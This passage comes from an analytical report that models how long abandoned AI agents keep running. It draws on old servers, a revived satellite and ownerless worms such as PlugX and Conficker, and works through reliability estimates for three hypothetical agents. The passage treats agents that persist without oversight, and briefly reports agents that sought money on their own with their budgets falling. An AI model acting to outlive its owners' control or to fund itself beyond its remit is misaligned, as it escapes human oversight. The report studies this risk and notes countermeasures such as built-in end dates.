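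People also ended some of these runs early, which would not happen to an abandoned computer. The operators of the NetWare and FreeBSD servers switched them off before their disks failed completely, and Hogan's employer planned to retire a server that still worked.

People often tell a story about a university that accidentally walled in a NetWare server and found it years later by following its network cable. It may be true, but nobody seems to have published a first-hand account, so it's weak evidence for how long an untouched computer can run.

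### A satellite that returned after 21 years

AMSAT-OSCAR 7, or AO-7, is a 29-kilogram satellite that relays amateur radio signals. King, Wiesenmeyer and Wiesenmeyer (2024) give its history in *AMSAT-OSCAR-7*. King, who managed the project, recalls that his team thought it had a good chance of lasting five years if the battery did. Outside experts estimated three years, or one at most. It was launched in November 1974 and worked for six and a half years. Then its battery cells short-circuited one after another, diverting the power its solar panels produced, and it stopped transmitting in mid-1981.

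In June 2002 a British radio amateur heard AO-7's Morse code again. King and colleagues think that one of the short-circuited battery cells had broken the circuit, which cells of that type don't normally do. Power from the solar panels could then bypass the dead battery and reach the transmitters. Three weeks later a volunteer sent the satellite a command, and it responded. It now works only in sunlight, and it often starts in a random mode when it comes out of the Earth's shadow.

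Another satellite, NASA's IMAGE, went silent in 2005, and an amateur found it transmitting again in 2018. Air & Space Magazine's *NASA’s On-Again, Off-Again Satellite* reports that NASA had hoped losing solar power during a 2007 eclipse would restart it, but heard nothing and declared it lost. The former mission director suspected a fault in the satellite's power system but wasn't sure how it had come back.

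Like an agent whose retired model becomes available again, both satellites show that a long silence doesn't prove that a system has ended.

AO-7 outlived the two other satellites launched on the same rocket. One was NOAA-4, a weather satellite of a type that lasted about five years because its camera coolers deteriorated. The other was Spain's INTASAT, which couldn't receive commands but had a timer that successfully ended its mission after two years. An agent's author could similarly add a line of code that stops the agent from running after a chosen date, which would be more reliable than waiting for something to break.

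NASA's two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, are better known but less relevant, because engineers have maintained them throughout. In 2024, for example, NASA moved some of Voyager 1's code away from a failed memory chip so that the probe could send usable data again.

### Worms without controllers

Computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves to other computers, are a closer comparison. They run on the open internet, and some keep running after the people who controlled them have gone.

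Computers infected with a July 2020 version of the PlugX worm regularly contacted a control server at a fixed internet address. By September 2023 the server no longer answered, and two researchers at the security company Sekoia then took over its address for $7 and recorded the requests that arrived. Their talk, *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses contacted the server's address each day. Over six months, the total was more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries.

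The worm no longer served its original controllers, but it was still dangerous. Aimé and Meslay warn that even a "dead" network of infected computers will accept commands from whoever controls the address. The same risk arises when an abandoned agent reads from a lapsed domain.

Many of these computers stopped running the worm because people removed it, not because it decayed. Sekoia worked with national authorities to send infected computers the worm's built-in self-delete command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the records of infected networks. Security Affairs reports that French authorities shared the method with partner countries through Europol, the European police agency. In January 2025, the FBI removed PlugX from thousands of machines, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX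 Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025).

Conficker, the Windows worm with a half-life of about 77 weeks, has been ownerless for longer. In many countries it disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on. Asghari and colleagues conclude that people with infected computers were less likely than average to upgrade them, and suggest that some infections may be on forgotten devices. National clean-up programmes made no measurable difference to the rate of decline. If abandoned agents are also more common on neglected computers, the average life of an office computer will be a poor guide to how long the agents last.

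Old computer worms still turn up in factories. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes infections that have persisted in industrial networks for years and sometimes decades. A blog post about the paper, *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), says that companies installing network monitoring for the first time often find 10 to 70 different worms. The infected computers are too old for modern security software, and production depends on them, so removing them would be costly and dangerous.

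These programs last because somebody needs the computers they run on. The owners pay for electricity and replace broken parts for their own reasons, which also keeps the worm running. Likewise, the planning agent's author has gone, but the office computer it runs on will get power and repairs as long as somebody else uses it.

### Why addresses are not machines

The number of internet addresses that contact a worm's control server can be much larger or smaller than the number of infected computers. Asghari and colleagues note that German internet providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months. A thousand infected computers in Germany could therefore appear as 7,000 addresses in a week. But a thousand infected computers behind one office router may share an address and be counted as one computer. The security group Shadowserver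 gave a similar warning with its own Conficker counts, quoted in Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP*.

The length of the count makes a large difference:

| Worm | Period counted | Different addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | All of 2009 | 223 million |
| Conficker | One day, early 2011 | At least 4 million |
| Conficker | All of 2013 | 120 million |
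| PlugX | One day, 2023–2024 | 90,000 to 100,000 |
| PlugX | Six months, 2023–2024 | More than 2.5 million |

SecurityWeek estimated that the 4 million daily addresses in 2011 represented about 2 million infected computers. By 2013, when the count was 120 million addresses, the number of infected computers had probably fallen to between one and two million. For PlugX, the six-month total is about 26 times the daily count. Changing addresses probably explain much of the difference, though new infections and computers that were only occasionally online would also raise the total.

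Asghari and colleagues reduced the problem by using the average number of different addresses per hour, since a computer rarely changes address within an hour. This figure is too low as a total because it misses computers that are switched off, but it still gives the rate of decline if the share of missed computers stays about the same. They left out India, where internet providers commonly put many customers behind one address.

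### Famous survivors and ordinary machines

The five old machines became known because they lasted. A file server that fails after six years rarely gets written about. Judging the whole group by its survivors, known as survivorship bias, makes very long lives look much more common than they are.

The Stratus server is a clear example, because it became famous by winning a contest. In 2010 the manufacturer asked customers around the world to nominate their longest-serving machines, and Hogan's won at 17 years. Stratus Technologies said at the time that its average server was "on the job for more than seven years". If servers left service at a constant rate after an average of seven years, the share still in use at age t would be

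S(t) = exp(−t / 7)

About 9% of servers would reach 17 years. Roughly 3%, or 30 in a thousand, would reach 24 and match Hogan's without anything special about them. Those servers had paid staff and duplicate parts, so a forgotten office PC would probably do worse.

AO-7 was also unusually lucky. Its builders used solar panels they found in a NASA attic, and learned only later that the manufacturer had treated them, probably for an earlier satellite, to withstand much more radiation than ordinary panels. The satellite also needed a very rare second battery failure to undo the effects of the first.

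To find out what is usual, someone would have to list a large group of unattended computers and check all of them years later, including the ones that had disappeared. Nobody seems to have done this. The Conficker records are the closest substitute, because they follow a whole population instead of only its oldest members. At the median decline of 37% a year,

share left after 10 years = 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%

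If the number of infected computers had fallen at that rate from two million in early 2011, about 1,200 would be left in early 2027. At 23% a year, the rate in the countries with the slowest decline, about 30,000 would be left. A growing share of the remaining infections is in places where people replace computers slowly, so the true number could be well above 1,200.

### Which of these advantages an agent can have

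The old machines had few outside dependencies, and each did a narrow job that hardly changed. Most ran for years without software updates, and all had steady power, except AO-7 during its silence and in the Earth's shadow. An agent can have some of these advantages, depending largely on where its model runs.

| Advantage | Agent with a hosted model | Agent with a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Few outside dependencies | No, it needs at least a provider, a paid account and the internet | Yes, if its information and tools are local too |
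| One narrow task | Yes | Yes |
| No software updates | Only for the scaffold, because the provider controls the model | Yes, if the author freezes everything |
| Stable power | Yes, with battery backup or a rented machine | Yes, but a GPU needs a larger backup |
| Someone to replace parts | For the provider's computers, but not necessarily the agent's own | Only if somebody else needs the machine |

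Going without updates is safer for some tasks than others. The Amiga communicated with the schools' boilers over its own radio link, so a change in web encryption couldn't cut it off, but such a change could cut off an agent that reads public websites.

The closest AI equivalent of the Amiga would be an agent that reads a building's temperature sensors, uses a small local model to describe anything unusual, and saves the description on the same computer. It could plausibly run for ten years or more if its software were frozen and someone kept using the machine. The planning agent would need the council's website and the neighbours' chat service even if it used a local model. With a hosted model, it would also depend on the model's provider, and none of the five old machines depended on anything like that.

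## Combining the parts: estimates for a hosted and a self-hosted agent

An agent that needs a model, a machine, tools and web pages can fail if any one of them does, so it will rarely last as long as its most durable part. The rules reliability engineers use to combine estimates for separate parts into an estimate for the whole also work for agents.

### Rules for combining parts

- **Fixed end dates.** An agent can't work past the earliest date on which something it needs will end, so that date sets an upper limit on its life.
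- **Necessary parts.** If the agent needs every part, and the parts fail independently, multiply their chances of survival. Their failure rates add up.
- **Interchangeable parts.** If any one part is enough, multiply the chances of failure. The result is the chance that all of them have failed.

For two parts with survival chances S₁ and S₂,

both needed: S = S₁ × S₂

either one enough: S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)

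Suppose an agent needs a home server that fails at a rate of 0.11 per year and a chat service that fails at 0.10. Their half-lives are 6.3 and 6.9 years. The agent stops working when either one fails, so its failure rate is the sum, 0.21 per year, and its half-life is 3.3 years. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) notes that the rates can be added whatever pattern the failures follow, so the method also works for a disk that becomes more likely to fail as it ages.

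NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards agency, includes a rule for systems that need at least r of their n parts. If each of five web pages has a 75.5% chance of surviving three years, the chance that all five survive is 25%. An agent that needs only three of the pages, in any combination, has a 90% chance of still having enough.

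The handbook also describes standby parts, which stay switched off until something else fails. Unlike a spare disk, which hardly wears out in storage, a backup model gets closer to its retirement date whether or not the agent calls it.

### When parts fail together

These multiplications assume that the parts fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that a shared cause can defeat the purpose of having a spare. One method they list, the beta-factor model, assumes that in a fixed share of each part's failures, its spare fails too.

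The earlier calculation for two copies of the same data gave a 0.02% chance that both drives would fail within a year. If 10% of drive failures had a shared cause (a hypothetical share), the chance would be

0.1 × 0.0136 + (0.9 × 0.0136)² ≈ 0.15%

or about eight times as high.

Many drives can have a bad year at the same time. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) reports failure rates for one Seagate model, the ST3000DM001. Among drives between one and two years old, the annual rate rose from 6 failures per 100 drives in spring 2013 to 61 in summer 2014, then fell to 28 by early 2015. The records don't show why. Across many drive models, when forecasts ignored the difference between good and bad years, ranges meant to contain 95% of annual failure counts contained only 44%.

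When parts can fail from a shared cause, the failure of one should also lower an observer's estimate of how reliable the others are. Bäckström, He and colleagues point out that in safety assessments, the estimate for one part can depend on the state of another. If one of an agent's tools goes offline, another tool on the same company's network is probably less reliable than it seemed before.

For necessary parts, shared causes can help, as in the earlier example of five tool servers.

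### Three agents abandoned on the same day

Suppose the owners of three agents abandon them on 6 December 2026. Every morning, each agent reads five web pages on different sites and writes a summary. It posts the summary through a large company's chat API and saves it in a shared document through a volunteer's MCP server. Its scaffold runs on a home server that normally restarts by itself after a power cut and installs no updates.

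Only the model differs:

- **Agent A** calls Claude Fable 5.2 by its exact name.
- **Agent B** calls an Azure deployment that upgrades automatically.
- **Agent C** runs an open-weight model on the home server's GPU.

An agent has full function if its model responds, both tools work and all five pages load. It has at least partial function if it can still summarise one page and deliver the result through one tool. "Any activity" means only that the scaffold still starts every morning, even if every request then fails.

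| Input | Value | Status | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home server's hardware | 0.06 failures per year | Measured on servers before 2003 | Hardware failure and power loss |
| Power cuts | One a year, with a 5% chance that the restart fails | Assumed | Hardware failure and power loss |
| GPU (agent C) | 0.01 failures per year | Assumed | Hardware failure and power loss |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (agent A) | No retirement before 9 November 2027 | Announced | Dating the retirement of a hosted model |
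| The same model after one year | 60% chance that it is still available | Assumed from past retirements | Dating the retirement of a hosted model |
| The same model after three and ten years | Retired | Assumed from past retirements | Dating the retirement of a hosted model |
| Azure upgrades (agent B) | One a year, with a 25% chance of breaking the agent | Assumed | When requests are moved to a newer model automatically |
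| Volunteer's MCP server | 0.030 failures per week | Measured over 12 weeks, assumed afterwards | How fast the web services an agent calls change or disappear |
| Chat API | 0.10 failures per year | Assumed | How fast the web services an agent calls change or disappear |
| Each web page | 96%, 88.5%, 75.5% and 62% chance of surviving 3 months, 1 year, 3 years and 10 years | Measured, with the first three values interpolated | How fast web pages disappear or change their content |
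| List of trusted certificate authorities | Works for three years, with a 10% chance after ten | Assumed | Expiring certificates and credentials, dropped protocols and date limits |

The earliest possible retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2 is 338 days after the owners leave. That date guarantees agent A its model until then but doesn't yet set an upper limit. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, so it could announce a retirement for that day as late as 10 September 2027.

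By 6 December 2027 the model will be about 13 months old. Five of the seven Claude snapshots from 2025 lasted that long, but Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 passed that age by only five days, so 60% seems a safer estimate than five sevenths. No dated Claude snapshot that Anthropic has retired lasted much beyond two years, so Fable 5.2 is listed in the table as gone after three years.

Agent B's rate has the weakest support. An upgrade can be as big a change as going from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, and there may be nothing to upgrade to. At one point Microsoft's schedule gave a retirement date for GPT-4.1 but no replacement. A 25% risk per upgrade allows for both problems, but the true risk could easily be half or twice that.

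### The estimates

For agent C after one year, the chance of full function is

0.896 × 0.990 × 0.204 × 0.905 × 0.885⁵ ≈ 9%

The factors are the home server, the GPU, the MCP server, the chat API and the five pages. For partial function one tool is enough, and the chance of losing all five pages within a year is negligible:

0.896 × 0.990 × [1 − (1 − 0.204)(1 − 0.905)] ≈ 82%

| | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
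|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full function** | | | | |
| Agent A | 52% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 49% | 7% | Under 0.1% | 0 |
| Agent C | 52% | 9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| **At least partial function** | | | | |
| Agent A | 97% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 91% | 64% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Agent C | 96% | 82% | 52% | 1% |
| **Any activity** | | | | |
| All three agents | 97% | 90% | 72% | 33% |

Half of the agents like A would lose even partial function within about 12 months, half of those like B within 18 months, and half of those like C within 38 months. Agent A still has an 84% chance of partial function just before 9 November 2027, when Anthropic retires the model and that chance drops to zero. Every other agent pinned to the same model through Anthropic would fail on the same day. Agents like B would fail more gradually, because Microsoft upgrades deployments region by region.

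The choice of model doesn't affect how long the scaffold keeps running. After three years, 72% of agents like A would still start every morning and call a model that no longer exists.

The ten-year figures are much less certain than the others. For eight recent drive models, Amer and Long estimate that a new drive has a 73% to 94% chance of lasting ten years, depending on the model and on whether failure rates keep falling. Only 2% of the running time in their data comes from drives more than eight years old. The failure rate used here for a whole server implies a 55% chance of running ten years without a hardware failure, which is plausible for a machine with no replacement parts.

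The certificate list is the other reason for the low ten-year figures. All the agent's web connections use the same list, so the 10% applies once to the whole agent. Applying it separately to five pages and two tools would give one chance in ten million.

### When self-hosting stops helping

Agent C's model will probably outlast agent A's, but that matters only if the rest of the agent still works. Agent A could lose its model as early as 9 November 2027, and there is an 88% chance that at least one of the two tools or five pages will have failed by then. If the job requires all seven, it will usually end because the volunteer's server or one of the pages fails, before the agent loses its model. Half of such agents will have lost at least one of the seven after about 14 weeks.

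The volunteer's server has the greatest effect, with a failure rate of about 1.6 per year, compared with 0.12 for agent C's home server and GPU combined. An agent that needs the volunteer's server therefore has a half-life of about 21 weeks whether it uses Claude or a local model, if it has no other online dependencies and Anthropic keeps the Claude model available during that time.

Self-hosting is more useful for partial function, because the agent can fall back on the chat API. If volunteers ran both tools, agent C's chance of partial function after three years would fall from 52% to 1%.

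### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and shows the chance of at least partial function.

| Change | A after 1 year | B after 3 years | C after 3 years | C after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 52% | 1% |
| No web pages or online tools | 54% | 34% | 70% | 30% |
| Large companies run both tools | 53% | 32% | 65% | 2% |
| Volunteers run both tools | 20% | Under 1% | 1% | 0 |
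| The agent repairs half of all tool and page failures | 52% | 30% | 61% | 2% |
| Monthly automatic updates, each with a 1% chance of stopping the scaffold | 44% | 18% | 36% | 3% |
| The home server stays off after its first power cut | 19% | 1% | 3% | 0 |

Removing the web from the task helps agent C far more than agents A and B, which would still need the internet to reach their models. If agent C reads sensors in the house and saves its notes on its own disk, missing pages and an old certificate list can't stop it, and it has a 30% chance of still working after ten years.

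Self-repair makes little difference to partial function, which requires only one working tool and one working page. It matters more if the agent needs all its tools and pages. Halving their failure rates would raise agent C's chance of full function after one year from 9% to 28%. This assumes that the agent repairs 50% of failures, which is optimistic for an agent that nobody designed to fix itself.

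Automatic updates make agent C less likely to be working after three years, but more likely after ten because they also replace the certificate list. However, they reduce the chance that the scaffold still starts after ten years, from 33% to 10%. An owner who turns off updates is therefore more likely to leave behind an agent that still runs after a decade, but that agent will probably be unable to connect to anything.

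Over three years, the power setting affects agent C more than self-repair or automatic updates do, so two agents that differ only in that setting could run for very different lengths of time.

Faster page loss would mainly reduce the chance of full function. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that about 27% of addresses on German university sites disappeared each year between 2013 and 2021. At that rate, the chance that all five pages survive the first year would fall from 54% to 21%, and agent C's chance of full function would fall from 9% to 3%. Its chance of partial function after three years would fall only from 52% to 47%.

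### Why a mixed group decays more and more slowly

Some abandoned agents need a preview model and a volunteer's server, while others do one simple job on a machine whose software doesn't change. The fragile ones fail first, so the durable ones make up a growing share of those still running.

Proschan described this effect in 1963 using failure records from the air conditioners of Boeing 720 aircraft. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) recounts that the combined records seemed to show a failure rate that fell over time, which is odd for machines that wear out. Each aircraft's own record was consistent with a constant rate, but the rates differed between aircraft. *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) shows that the low-rate group's share of such a mixture rises over time.

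Suppose that 90% of abandoned agents have a half-life of one year and 10% have a half-life of ten years (both hypothetical). The share left after t years is

S(t) = 0.9 × 0.5ᵗ + 0.1 × 0.5^(t/10)

| Years since abandonment | Agents left | Durable agents among those left | Failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 54% | 17% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 31% | 28% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 10% | 72% | 0.25 |
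| 10 | 5% | 98% | 0.08 |

In this example, an agent that has lasted five years is much more likely to have been durable from the start, but no individual agent becomes more reliable.

A forecast based only on the first year would therefore be far too low. In that year 54% of the agents survive, and if that rate stayed constant, 0.2% would be left after ten years, or about 2,200 out of a million, compared with about 51,000 under the mixture.

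Records from Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, also show many short-lived accounts and a few persistent ones. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) counted 181,946 agent accounts, most of which posted a handful of times and stopped. It identified 30,076 that ran autonomously and posted enough to study, but only 7,646 of those were active in two or more calendar weeks. In *Form Without Function* (2026), 92.7% of the agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped before the end of a 40-day window.

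Like the earlier Moltbook figure, these figures measure posting, not technical failure. The second study counted an agent as stopped after just over two days without a post.

### What the estimates leave out

The largest omission from these estimates is money. Agents A and B need someone to pay for model calls, and all three need someone to pay for electricity and an internet connection. If agent B's payments stopped at a hypothetical rate of 0.2 per year, its chance of partial function after three years would fall from 25% to 14%. An agent is unlikely to solve this by trying to earn the money itself. Masumori and colleagues report that their agents found that ways of making money were blocked, and that login failures increased as the agents' budgets fell.

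The estimates also count any response as a success. But a page that loads may now cover a different subject, and an agent may fill its memory with outdated notes and post nonsense every morning. Sites that start blocking automated visitors and logins that a person must renew would further lower the chance that the agent keeps working.

People can also shorten an agent's life by switching it off, uninstalling it or throwing away the computer. If they removed abandoned agents at the Conficker worm's median rate of decline, 37% a year, the chance of any activity after three years would fall from 72% to 18%, and after ten years from 33% to 0.3%. This counts some hardware failures twice, because Conficker's decline also includes computers that people replaced after they broke. But somebody who still uses the home server could repair it after a failure, and the agent would start again the next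 morning.
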